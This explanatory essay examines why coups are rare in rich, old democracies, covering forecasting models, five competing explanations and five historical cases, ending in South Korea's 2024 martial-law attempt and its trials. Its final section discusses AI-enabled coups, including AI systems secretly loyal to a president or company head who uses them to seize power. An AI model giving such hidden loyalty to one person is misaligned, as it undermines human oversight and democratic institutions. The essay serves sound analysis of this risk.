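The IMF model predicts coups rather well. Cebotari and colleagues tested it on 2020 to 2022, which they had kept out of the training data, and every country that had a coup except Myanmar, nine out of ten, was among the 25 it ranked as most at risk. The model would rank a country-year with a coup as riskier than one without about 88 per cent of the time. Much of that success comes from easy comparisons, such as Mali with Norway, so the score is little help in comparing one rich democracy with another.

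*State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, uses these results in a wider account of why states break down. It divides the predictors into slow-moving weaknesses, such as poverty and poor governance, and sudden shocks, such as a recession or a rise in violence. Shocks raise the risk of a coup much more where the weaknesses are present. The team's 2024 paper found that shocks had almost no effect in countries with strong institutions and economies. That is encouraging for rich democracies, although these data, too, leave out the 1930s.

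None of these findings identifies causes, as the IMF team say. Their best single predictor was the share of people aged 65 or over. The risk of a coup fell as that share rose, until the share reached 5 or 6 per cent. Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d’État*, similarly found a disproportionate risk of successful coups in countries with a median age of 25.5 or less. Older populations usually have higher incomes, better health and fewer young men out of work, and any of these, rather than age itself, might explain the lower risk.

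The strongest predictor in LSE's report was the influence of the military in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. But an army with a large say in government has already gone some of the way towards a coup. The variable helps with forecasting but doesn't explain how the army gained that influence. The students' models also gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 or the storming of government buildings in Brazil in 2023. The students concluded that data on structural conditions cannot detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms.

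The effects of income, democracy and past coups are hard to separate because most rich countries are old democracies that have not had a coup for generations. The useful cases are the few countries that break this pattern, such as India, a democracy that was very poor for decades and has never had a coup, or Argentina, which was fairly rich and had twenty coup attempts. Democratic age and coup history can even be nearly the same measurement. When a democracy begins with the fall of a military regime, its age and the time since its last coup may differ by only a few years. Svolik's two decades and the IMF team's 23 years may therefore reflect the same effect.

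Fixed effects are the standard way to separate causes from lasting background conditions. Their best-known use in this field is in *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared. Richer countries are generally more democratic, but this relationship disappeared when the economists added country fixed effects. Countries that grew faster than others did not become more democratic as a result. The economists argued that events far back in a country's history had led it towards both prosperity and democracy, or towards neither.

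Their study examined how democratic countries are, but the same doubt applies to coups. Sweden may be rich because of the same thing that prevents coups there. If so, Sweden could lose much of its income and remain safe, and another country could grow just as rich without gaining Sweden's protection. This is hard to test because fixed effects can detect the influence of income only from changes within countries, and no rich, old democracy has become poor since 1950.

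## Competing explanations of why rich democracies have so few coups

Researchers do not agree on why coups are rare in rich democracies. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, said in a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, that he does not know why economic development or regime type affects the risk of coups. He said that none of the proposed explanations is "clearly head and shoulders above the rest".

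Five explanations are relevant to the dispute about AI-enabled coups. According to some, a plotter in a rich democracy cannot get enough people to help, while according to others, hardly anyone there wants to plot.

### Soldiers wait for one another

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh was arguing against two older views. One is that a coup is like a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, and the other is that it is like a violent election, won by the more popular side. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they had backed whoever seemed likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

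Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Imagine an army of ten equal units, in which a coup succeeds if at least six join. A unit gains 1 by joining a winning coup, loses 5 by joining a losing one, and gets 0 by standing aside. If p is the probability of success, joining is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5.

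This is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

The game has two stable outcomes, meaning that no commander can do better by being the only one to change course. If every commander expects the others to stay in barracks, joining would mean losing 5, so they all stay and the government survives. If every commander expects the others to join, joining gains 1 and staying in barracks gains nothing, so they all join and the government falls. Either outcome is possible with the same ten commanders holding the same opinion of the president.

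Suppose each commander thinks that each of the other nine has a 50 per cent chance of joining, independently of the rest. The probability that at least five of them will join is then also 50 per cent, so joining is worth −2 and nobody does. If the estimate for each colleague rises to 67 per cent, the probability of success is about 86 per cent and joining is worthwhile. Joining becomes worthwhile when the estimate reaches about 65 per cent. The plotters can therefore win without changing anyone's politics if they can raise the officers' estimates of one another from 50 to about 65 per cent.

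Plotters head for the radio station because a broadcast reaches every commander, and each of them knows that the others have heard it. A telephone call influences only one. Singh advises the speaker to announce that the coup has already won and that the important commanders support it, rather than argue that the cause is just. Seized buildings make this announcement believable, because a government in full control would not have lost them. Coups led by generals succeed more often than coups led by captains, which Singh attributes to the generals' greater influence over what other officers hear and believe.

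Changing the rewards also matters, but less than one might expect. If a unit hates the government so much that it values victory at 2 instead of 1, it still needs to believe the coup has more than a 71 per cent chance of success before joining. Threats can lower that threshold further. If instead the winners would punish units that stood aside, so that neutrality costs 2 when the coup succeeds, the threshold falls to 62.5 per cent.

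On this theory, rich democracies have few coups because their soldiers have never seen one succeed and do not expect their colleagues to join one. The theory predicts that coups will cluster in countries that have had them recently, and they do, but the evidence that one coup causes the next is weaker when researchers compare each country only with itself. The theory also predicts that a strong force can lose if its members start to doubt one another. By Orbach's account, the plotters in Moscow in 1991 had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers, and the plotters called off the attack on parliament because they were unsure that their troops would obey.

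Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided commanders were leaning towards them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to crush the revolt, and nobody with influence could support it any longer. Singh could reply that the order worked by changing what officers expected of one another, but it could do so only because they shared a belief about whom they ought to obey.

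The theory also cannot explain why Sweden settled into the safe outcome and Bolivia did not, because both outcomes are stable in the game.

### Officers believe they should obey

Samuel Huntington gave the classic account of military obedience in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called "objective control", civilians decide when and why to use force and leave officers to decide how to fight. Officers with this independence concentrate on their expertise, stay out of politics and defer to the civilian government.

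A professional norm changes the payoffs of the game. An officer who thinks it deeply wrong to overthrow an elected government may value joining a winning coup at −1. That officer would then refuse to join, however likely the coup was to succeed. If five of the ten units have officers like this, a coup that needs six units cannot succeed, whatever the other officers expect. This explanation, unlike the others, predicts that officers will refuse to join even a coup they think will win.

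American officers learn the norm. Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), quotes a former West Point commandant who said that soldiers had been raised on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Coup Traps* (2005), describe how a government can build loyalty by screening recruits, promoting the officers who prove most loyal, and controlling some of the information that soldiers receive. They regard the army's loyalty as the main barrier to a coup because plotters, unlike rebels, do not have to raise and pay for their own army.

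But Brooks also cites surveys in which a significant number of American military personnel did not think they should be apolitical or nonpartisan. Rejecting that norm is not the same as being willing to join a coup, but the surveys suggest that officers hold it less firmly than their training implies. NDU Press (2015) also warns that when bureaucracy erodes professionalism, members become more loyal to the organisation than to the society they are meant to serve.

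Political armies can be obedient too. Communist parties kept their officers thoroughly political, and up to the early 1980s no communist army had overthrown its party in a coup. Professionalism also cannot explain obedience if "professional" just means "obedient". In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) asked how a society can have an army that is both strong and subordinate, and found the models of Huntington and his main rival, Morris Janowitz, unattractive after the Cold War. In *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025), he still concluded that thirty years of American experience had shown the importance of norms, but he thought that the central norm, that civilians have the right to be wrong, put military professionalism under strain.

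Norms and expectations support each other. According to a historian's blog post, ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), laws and institutions can restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to be restrained. An officer who believes in the constitution will find it much easier to refuse an illegal order if he or she expects fellow officers to refuse too.

The norm that officers leave politics to civilians offers less protection against an executive takeover. Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* quotes Huntington's view that professional officers will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority". A president who sets out to remove the checks on the office already has that authority, so officers must decide for themselves when the president's orders have stopped being lawful.

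### Elections offer a cheaper route to power

Democracy gives ambitious people a legal way to win office and aggrieved groups a legal way to remove a government they hate. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* cites the philosopher Karl Popper's defence of democracy as the only system in which citizens can get rid of governments without bloodshed.

Suppose holding office is worth 10 to an opposition party, a failed coup is worth −5, and a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success. Attempting one is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so a party with no other route to power would try it. A party with a 45 per cent chance of winning an honest election would wait, because waiting is worth 4.5. If the government rigs the election and cuts that chance to 10 per cent, waiting is worth only 1, and a coup is again the better option.

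By this arithmetic, a coin toss with the same odds would work as well as an election. But an election also confers legitimacy, the general belief that the winner is entitled to govern, which Collier and Hoeffler list among the sources of the army's loyalty. Elections may therefore prevent coups both by making plotting less attractive and by making soldiers less willing to help.

This explanation predicts fewer coup attempts, and fewer successes, where the opposition has a real chance of winning elections. It fits well with the vulnerability of regimes that rig elections, and with a change in what coup leaders say. Singh told Democracy Paradox that many coup leaders during the Cold War openly claimed that soldiers would govern better than politicians. Since then, they have tended to insist that they are defending democracy and will restore it soon. Foreign governments that cut off aid after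 coups have given them a reason to say this even if they don't mean it, but coup leaders evidently expect their audience to care about elections.

In data on 254 plots in Africa since 1960, some of which became attempted or successful coups, Collier and Hoeffler found that the degree of democracy had no significant effect on the risk of a plot, while a doubling of income reduced it by 14 per cent. Few of those countries had long experience of honest elections, so the result is weak evidence about long-established democracies such as Denmark. Public support for democracy does not always prevent coup attempts either. Lesotho had one even though an overwhelming majority of its people rejected military rule in opinion surveys, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh notes that well-established autocracies such as China rarely if ever have successful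 coups, so a country can avoid them without competitive elections.

Presidents who expect to lose, or who have reached a term limit, have the opposite incentive. An honest election would remove them from office, which gives them a reason to attempt a takeover.

### The gain shrinks as a country grows richer

*Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) quotes Przeworski and Limongi's full explanation of why rich democracies survive. Political groups can accept election results and get a share of national income, or they can fight for all of it. Taking everything brings a smaller gain in a rich country because extra consumption is worth less to people who already consume a lot. Fighting also destroys capital such as factories, and Przeworski and Limongi argued that a rich country takes longer to recover.

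Whether the gain really shrinks depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists often assume that a person's utility, meaning how much the consumption is worth to that person, rises with its logarithm. Imagine a group that gets half of a national income y under democracy and would get all of it under its own dictatorship. Its gain is

log y − log(y/2) = log 2,

which is the same in Switzerland as in Mali. The gain shrinks only if utility levels off faster than the logarithm does. If utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, the gain is 1/y, and a country ten times as rich offers a tenth of the temptation. Traversa, in *Desarrollo económico y estabilidad democrática*, worked through a full model with taxes, elections and a possible civil conflict, and found that income cancels out there as well. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to make rich democracies safer.

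Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, reached the conclusion by a different route. In his model, parties decide after an election whether to accept the result or fight for a dictatorship. People who lose the fight live in fear, and so get less enjoyment from everything they consume. He wrote their utility as μ log c, where c is consumption and μ is less than 1. The loss of utility from living under a hostile dictatorship therefore grows with income. With μ at 0.7 and income measured in units of $250, as in Traversa's example, the loss is 0.62 at an income of $2,000 and 1.04 at $8,000.

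Traversa moved μ inside the logarithm, making the utility log(μc). The utility loss is then 0.36 at every income, and wealth no longer protects democracy in the model. Traversa calls Przeworski's model circular because placing μ outside the logarithm already assumes the conclusion. That assumption may still be true. Rich people may well care more than poor people about living without fear, but that is a psychological claim that algebra cannot prove.

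Boix and Stokes made two other objections. First, a dictator takes a share of total national output, which is larger in a rich country, so the prize grows with wealth unless diminishing returns cancel the increase. Second, if total control is worth less in a rich country, dictators there should also have less reason to keep it, and rich dictatorships should become democracies more often, which Przeworski and Limongi denied. In the 1950–1990 data, the annual rate of such transitions rose from under 1 per cent in the poorest countries to 6 per cent at incomes of $6,000 to $7,000, then fell to 2.9 per cent above that. But there were so few rich dictatorships that the 6 per cent rate reflects about two transitions and the 2.9 per cent rate about one. With data going back to the mid-nineteenth century, Boix and Stokes found that income had a large effect on transitions to democracy. This counts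 against Przeworski and Limongi's denial but supports their idea that wealth lowers the stakes.

The best evidence for the explanation is Svolik's finding that economic development lowers the risk of executive takeovers as well as coups. Officers' reluctance to rebel would not by itself lower the risk of executive takeovers. Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, consider the overall evidence ambiguous and argue that who owns the wealth matters as much as how much there is. Large landowners have the most to fear from elected governments, which can tax land and make it easier for farm workers to leave. They found that democracies stop failing at a much lower income in countries where land ownership is fairly equal. Average income may therefore partly be a proxy for the decline of large landowners, who have an unusually strong motive for a coup.

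All these models assume that people seize power to consume more. Davidson and colleagues list other possible motives, including personal glory, ideology and the belief that catastrophe will follow if someone else is in charge, but they don't say how common these motives are. There is no obvious reason why a country's wealth would weaken an ideological motive for seizing power.

### A complex economy needs willing people

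Soldiers who occupy a ministry cannot do the work of its staff, so Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup also needs the cooperation of civil servants and the wider workforce. The more specialised the work, the harder it is to replace the workers or supervise them at gunpoint. A general who foresees months of strikes, blackouts and missing tax records has a good reason not to attempt a coup. Coups in advanced economies should therefore be rare, and some that succeed at first should collapse later.

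Military governments can end up handing back power, as one did in Ghana. Davidson told AXRP that soldiers belong to the same society as everyone else, so they cannot simply force people to cooperate when the country is plainly doing badly. But Ghana was a poor country, so its case does not show that complexity leads military governments to give up power.

Dictators have also run complex economies for long periods. East Germany's ruling party governed an industrial state without free elections for about forty years. Most people who disliked the government still went to work, because they needed their wages. They faced the same problem as Singh's soldiers. A strike by ten million people can bring down a government, but nobody wants to go first, because a strike by ten people only gets them fired. Singh concluded that street protests and mass civil action are unlikely to stop a coup that is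 otherwise succeeding. Orbach disagrees and points to the crowds that surrounded the plotters' tanks in Turkey in 2016.

### Refusal and motive

All five explanations predict very few military coups in rich, old democracies. They differ in how the protection works and where else it should apply.

| Explanation | Works mainly through | Protection against a takeover by a president | Protection of a poor but old democracy |
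|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers expect others to stand aside | Refusal | Weak, because the president already commands obedience | Strong |
| Officers' norm of obedience | Refusal | Weak until the orders are plainly illegal | Strong |
| Elections as a cheaper route | Motive | Weak if the president expects to lose | Strong |
| Smaller gain in a rich country | Motive | Strong | Weak |
| Complex economy | Refusal | Moderate, if officials and workers refuse | Weak |

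The last two columns help distinguish the explanations, which have different implications there. India had no coup during decades of poverty, so neither wealth nor a complex economy can fully explain why democracies avoid coups. Svolik did not find that age protects democracies against takeovers, which fits the explanations based on soldiers and elections, but his data included too few takeovers for a strong test.

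For the dispute about AI, the column on refusal and motive matters most. Write the annual hazard of a coup as

h = m × c,

where m is the probability that someone well placed would try to seize power if sure of getting help, and c is the probability that enough people would give that help. Suppose m is 5 per cent and c is 2 per cent in one country, while in another m is 0.2 per cent and c is 50 per cent. Both have a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, or one coup in a thousand years. Now suppose that a plotter could do without helpers, so that c becomes 1. The hazard in the first country rises fiftyfold, to 5 per cent a year. In the second it only doubles, to 0.2 per cent. People who fear AI-enabled coups think that rich democracies resemble the first country. Someone who expects the historical rate to continue either thinks that they resemble the second or doubts that plotters will ever be able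 to do without helpers.

The historical rate cannot show which explanation is right, because it depends only on the product of m and c. No coup occurs whether a general is happy to retire or wants power but knows that the colonels would refuse. More years without a coup would not help much. If two explanations both imply an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent, then 1,900 country-years without a successful coup are equally probable under each. Even if one implied 0.05 per cent and the other 0.1 per cent, the record would favour the lower figure by only 2.6 to 1, or by 1.3 to 1 if those years carry as much information as 520 independent ones.

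Failed coup attempts are more informative than an absence of attempts. They prove that someone had the motive, and the way they failed can show whether soldiers, officials or workers refused to help.

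## Who cooperated and who refused in coups against richer or older democracies

Of the five cases below, the military coups in Germany in 1920, France in 1961 and Spain in 1981 failed, as did the executive takeover in South Korea in 2024. The military coup in Chile in 1973 succeeded against one of the oldest democracies in Latin America.

| Case | Income per head, compared with Argentina's in 1975 | Age of the democracy | How long the attempt lasted |
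|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 1920 | About a third | 16 months | Nearly 5 days |
| France (Algiers), April 1961 | About 95% | 15 years since the war, under 3 with its new constitution | About 4 days |
| Chile, September 1973 | About 60% | 41 years of elected governments | Under a day, then 16 years of military rule |
| Spain, February 1981 | About 115% | Under 4 years | About 18 hours |
| South Korea, December 2024 | About 300% | 37 years | About 6 hours |

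The incomes are approximate and follow the long-run estimates begun by the economist Angus Maddison. France's income was so close to the Argentine threshold that a different price series could put it above and add one more failed attempt to the count for rich democracies.

If machines obeying the plotters had replaced the people who refused, the effect on each coup would have depended on who those people were. Clerks, engineers, legislators and judges could still have refused if the machines had replaced only soldiers.

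### Germany: workers and officials

In early 1920 the German government was disbanding irregular units to meet the Treaty of Versailles limits. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, refused to give up the Ehrhardt Brigade, an elite force of 5,000 to 6,000 men, and ordered it to occupy the capital. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his senior officers to defend the government buildings. All but two refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The cabinet fled minutes before the brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate, and Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

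The soldiers' refusal therefore helped the coup, but a general strike stopped it. The Social Democratic ministers called the strike as they left, and up to 12 million workers joined. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, no newspapers appeared, and the lower ranks of the civil service stopped work. Kapp threatened strikers with the death penalty, to no effect. Several well-known conservatives declined the posts he offered them. He gave up on 17 March, and Lüttwitz resigned the next day after his own commanders deserted him.

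The German workers' refusal to cooperate with Kapp is the best evidence that a modern economy cannot run without willing people, although Germany then had only a third of Argentina's later income. Officials were less united than the workers. Those in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp, while many senior civil servants elsewhere sympathised with him but waited to see who would win.

Replacing Kapp's soldiers with machines would have helped him little, since he already held Berlin. If Noske had had machines that obeyed him, they would have stopped the coup at the Brandenburg Gate. To survive the strike, Kapp needed machines that could run the power stations, the presses and the ministries. He would still have had millions of opponents, some of them armed, but he could have governed without their work.

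### France and Spain: the head of state

On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers seized Algiers for four retired French generals led by Maurice Challe. The generals wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, and they counted on the rest of the army there, several hundred thousand men, to join them. People in Paris expected a parachute landing.

De Gaulle went on television in uniform on 23 April and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios. Many then ignored rebel officers or deliberately worked slowly, and air crews flew transport planes to France to keep them from the rebels. Some senior commanders had already been stalling. About ten million workers in France struck for an hour on 24 April. Challe surrendered on 26 April.

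De Gaulle's broadcast would have had no effect on machines that took orders only from Challe. Challe would have kept Algiers and the planes, and could probably have reached Paris. Replacing soldiers with machines would have removed the refusal that decided the outcome. Even so, the one-hour strike suggests that French workers would have stopped work for longer if paratroopers had arrived, and Challe, like Kapp, would then have had to govern during a strike.

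In Spain, on the evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, in storming parliament and holding the legislators hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters told other regional commanders that King Juan Carlos was on their side. The king telephoned the commanders to deny this, and shortly after one in the morning he condemned the coup on television. Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered around noon.

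General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci kept the troops in the Madrid region out of the coup. He reportedly said later that he would have stormed parliament if the king had told him to. If so, his personal loyalty to the king, who happened to support democracy, protected it in Madrid that night, and Huntington's professional norm played little part.

Machines loyal to Milans would have ignored the king, but they would have given Milans control of only Valencia. About a dozen regional commanders commanded the rest of the army, and most had not joined the coup. Those generals could still have refused even if machines had replaced every private and sergeant in Spain. The plotters would have gained far more from a system that let one person command all the machines at once.

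### South Korea: soldiers, lawyers and legislators

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. The German research institute GIGA (2025) classifies this as an attempted self-coup. South Korea was much richer than any democracy that failed in Treisman's data, so wealth had not removed the motive for a coup.

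The Constitutional Court later described Yoon's orders in a ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). He told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough legislators arrived to vote. He called the national police chief six times, and the police sealed off the building. The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to trace 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders.

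Many of the people who received these orders disobeyed them or carried them out as slowly as they could. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), by a law professor in Seoul, describes several of them. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who was ordered to bring out the legislators, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that the orders were illegal, and the corps stayed in its barracks, though other units sent troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a call from Yoon asking him to help with arrests.

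The best-known refusal came from Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul. Won reports that he turned down three requests and delayed the troops' helicopters by 40 minutes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, obtained the helicopters' radio transcript, according to which they circled for only 12 minutes before getting clearance at 11.11 p.m. If the first request came at 10.46, as Won reports, clearance took 25 minutes. Whichever figure is right, the first helicopters reached the Assembly at 11.40, more than 80 minutes before the vote.

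The conduct of the soldiers on the ground therefore probably mattered more. Some broke windows and got into the main building. But Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who had orders to drag out legislators and disperse the crowd, did very little, and nobody fired. Legislators climbed walls to get past the police, and civilians blocked the soldiers' way to the main hall. At 1.02 a.m. all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, 39 more than the majority required in the 300-seat Assembly. A helicopter with reinforcements landed 12 minutes later. Yoon withdrew the decree before dawn.

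Many people did cooperate. GIGA stresses that Yoon had put personal loyalists, some from his old high school, into key security posts, and that significant parts of the deployed units complied. Troops occupied the election commission's headquarters and took the phones of staff on duty. Other soldiers were ordered to secure the commission's servers but killed time instead, some by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to the Assembly but did not have them arrest legislators.

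The Constitutional Court attributed the successful vote to public resistance and the passivity of soldiers and police. According to GIGA, the opposition and the public deserve most of the credit, and a less amateurish attempt might have worked. The two accounts are compatible, because unarmed people can keep soldiers out of a doorway only if the soldiers are unwilling to hurt them.

Kim Moon-sang first refused flight clearance 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could have known who would win. This is hard to explain if officers simply back the likely winner. His refusal fits a professional norm or plain routine better. He refused because the crews would not explain the purpose of their flight, and a machine with the same rule would also have refused.

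Machines that obeyed Yoon would very probably have changed the result that night by crossing the bridge and clearing the chamber before the vote. The ministers' refusal to countersign the decree would not have stopped him, since he went ahead without their signatures. He would then have had to deal with the courts, the civil service and the workforce, and it is much less certain that he would have won. South Korean leaders carried out successful self-coups in 1972 and 1980, as Asia Times points out, but the country was then far poorer and had no established democracy.

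### The Korean judgments

The courts took much longer to act than the legislature. After the Assembly impeached Yoon, his security service blocked the first attempt to detain him, and investigators did not take him into custody until 15 January 2025. The Constitutional Court removed him from office that April. Guards that never wavered might have kept him in his residence indefinitely, despite the warrant.

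A South Korean trial court sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol to life imprisonment for insurrection on 19 February 2026. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* summarises the judgment. The court also sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years and Cho Ji-ho, the police chief, to 12. It acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because it lacked proof that they knew of and agreed to the unconstitutional aim. Plotters can evidently get some help from people who may not know the plot's aim.

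Yoon has appealed, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (Hwang 2026, *Two years after martial law*). Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest and other offences became final in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's 15-year sentence and ordered a retrial. It found too little evidence that he meant to subvert the constitution when he proposed calling ministers together before martial law was declared. The court upheld his conviction for what he did after the declaration, which included seeking ministers' signatures and discussing plans to cut off power and water to some media outlets (The New Indian Express, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, 2026).

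In the most recent ruling, on 4 December 2026, an appeal court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The drone operation, which used a specialised command, went ahead, while the part of the plan that required hundreds of soldiers to face a crowd at close range broke down.

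### Chile: the refusers had already gone

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean navy occupied the port of Valparaíso before dawn, and the air force later bombed the presidential palace. By mid-afternoon President Salvador Allende was dead and a junta under General Augusto Pinochet controlled the country. Svolik finds that the risk of a coup drops once a democracy is about two decades old, and Chile's was well past that age.

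Chilean officers had also refused to cooperate, but before the day of the coup. General René Schneider, the head of the army, insisted on respecting the result of the 1970 election, and plotters killed him that October in a botched kidnapping. His successor, Carlos Prats, put down a revolt by a tank regiment in June 1973, then resigned in August when he lost the support of his fellow generals. On the day of the coup, the plotters bypassed the commanders of the navy and the national police, who had not joined them, and put their own men in charge.

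The others who could have refused to cooperate were weak or on the plotters' side. Three weeks before the coup, the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 to accuse Allende's government of breaking the constitution, and called on the officers serving in his cabinet to end the violations. Truck owners were on strike against the elected government, whereas Kapp's opponents had gone on strike against the coup.

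The Chilean plotters did not need obedient machines, because they could replace the people who refused with people who would cooperate. Such machines would have saved them some time and perhaps made a murder unnecessary. Chile is evidence against the view that a long habit of democracy is enough to protect it, although the country's income was well below the Argentine line and its economy was in crisis.

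### How one group's refusal depends on another's

Legislators, judges and heads of state can refuse to recognise a coup, but they rely on other people to act on that refusal. The king of Spain needed generals who would obey him. The Korean vote mattered because soldiers and police treated it as the end of their mission. If machines replaced soldiers, these authorities could still object, but there might be nobody to enforce their objections.

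Workers and officials can also obstruct a coup, because a power station stops without its staff no matter who controls the streets. But it can take days for their refusal to work to matter. The German strike took four days to bring Kapp down, while the attempts in Madrid and Seoul were over within a day, too soon for a strike to have much effect. A plotter who had replaced only the soldiers would therefore be more likely to survive the first night, but would face the greatest danger in the following days.

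The cases also point to different answers about whom a machine should obey. Machines built to obey the head of state would have quickly ended the revolts in Algiers and Valencia. In Seoul, the head of state was himself trying to seize power, and the same machines would have cleared parliament on his orders.

### Gaps in the record

Five cases are very few, and their selection affects the result. Four were included because they failed, and almost any failed coup involves somebody who refused. In May 1958, three years before Challe's revolt, French officers in Algiers defied the government and threatened to land troops in Paris. Parliament gave way and voted de Gaulle into office, so the episode is not plainly a coup, but the army's threat worked. Starting the French cases in 1958 instead of 1961 would give a less flattering picture of French soldiers.

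Refusals that stop a coup early can also go unrecorded. In 1978, Tejero met other officers in a Madrid café to plan the capture of the Spanish cabinet. Somebody informed on them before they could act, and a court sentenced Tejero to seven months in prison. That plot left a record because of the informer, but plots abandoned after a few quiet refusals usually leave none. Choosing failed coups as examples exaggerates how often refusal decides the outcome. Missing the abandoned plots has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the cases where refusal worked best, and nobody knows which error is larger.

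## The argument that AI removes the need for cooperation

Davidson and colleagues accept that mature democracies rarely have military coups, or even attempts at them. They attribute this to soldiers there being loyal and expecting one another to be loyal. This combines two of the five explanations for the rarity of coups, officers' norm of obedience and soldiers' tendency to wait for one another, both of which depend on soldiers refusing to take part.

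They say less about motive. Davidson told AXRP that very many people want more power and that many of them will have a lot of control over AI. But wanting more power is very different from wanting to overthrow a democracy, and Davidson thought it less likely than not that the head of an AI company would do something so egregious.

The case that AI would change the record has four premises:

1. AI could replace soldiers and officials.
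2. The replacements might obey one person, openly or secretly.
3. Opponents might lack comparable AI.
4. A plotter might need to control only part of an automated army.

Not every plotter needs all four. Davidson thinks a president could succeed without better AI than anyone else if the army's machines openly followed the president's orders. The head of a company has no such authority over the army, and would probably need machines that were secretly loyal, as well as superior AI to create and conceal that loyalty.

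### How far machines have replaced soldiers

The first premise depends on how many AI systems can be run as well as how skilled they are. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of their systems, each working day and night. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They expect armed forces to be cautious about such robots but to adopt them anyway, for fear of losing a war to a country that already has them.

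Ukraine has gone a long way toward replacing soldiers with machines. Its ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). At that pace, the number doubles about every four months. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes the front line as "increasingly held by machines". In November, Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reported on an assault by robots alone, which Russian drones defeated.

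Such assaults are unusual. In the units that use robots most, about 19 out of 20 robot tasks are supply or evacuation, according to Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*. A human operator steers most of the robots from a distance, which takes the soldier out of danger but leaves a person who can refuse an order. Still, if one operator runs several machines, a plotter could need to win over fewer people.

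Supply work can affect the outcome of a coup. In Algiers in 1961, air crews helped defeat the rebel generals by flying transport planes out of their reach. But Yoon's troops in Seoul had to enter a building and remove unarmed people, preferably without killing them, which is much harder for a robot than carrying ammunition along a track.

The United States is reorganising its forces around these machines. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, after the Pentagon had run into severe bottlenecks in buying and fielding cheap drones. He also promised career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", meaning human personnel.

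Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if there is no legislation.

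All this is far from replacing soldiers, so the first premise is still a forecast. A government would also need years to replace an army and would have to do it largely in public view, which would give legislators and voters time to decide whom the machines should obey. Davidson and colleagues reply that a war, or the fear of one, could shorten that time, and that people may dismiss warnings about coups as speculation.

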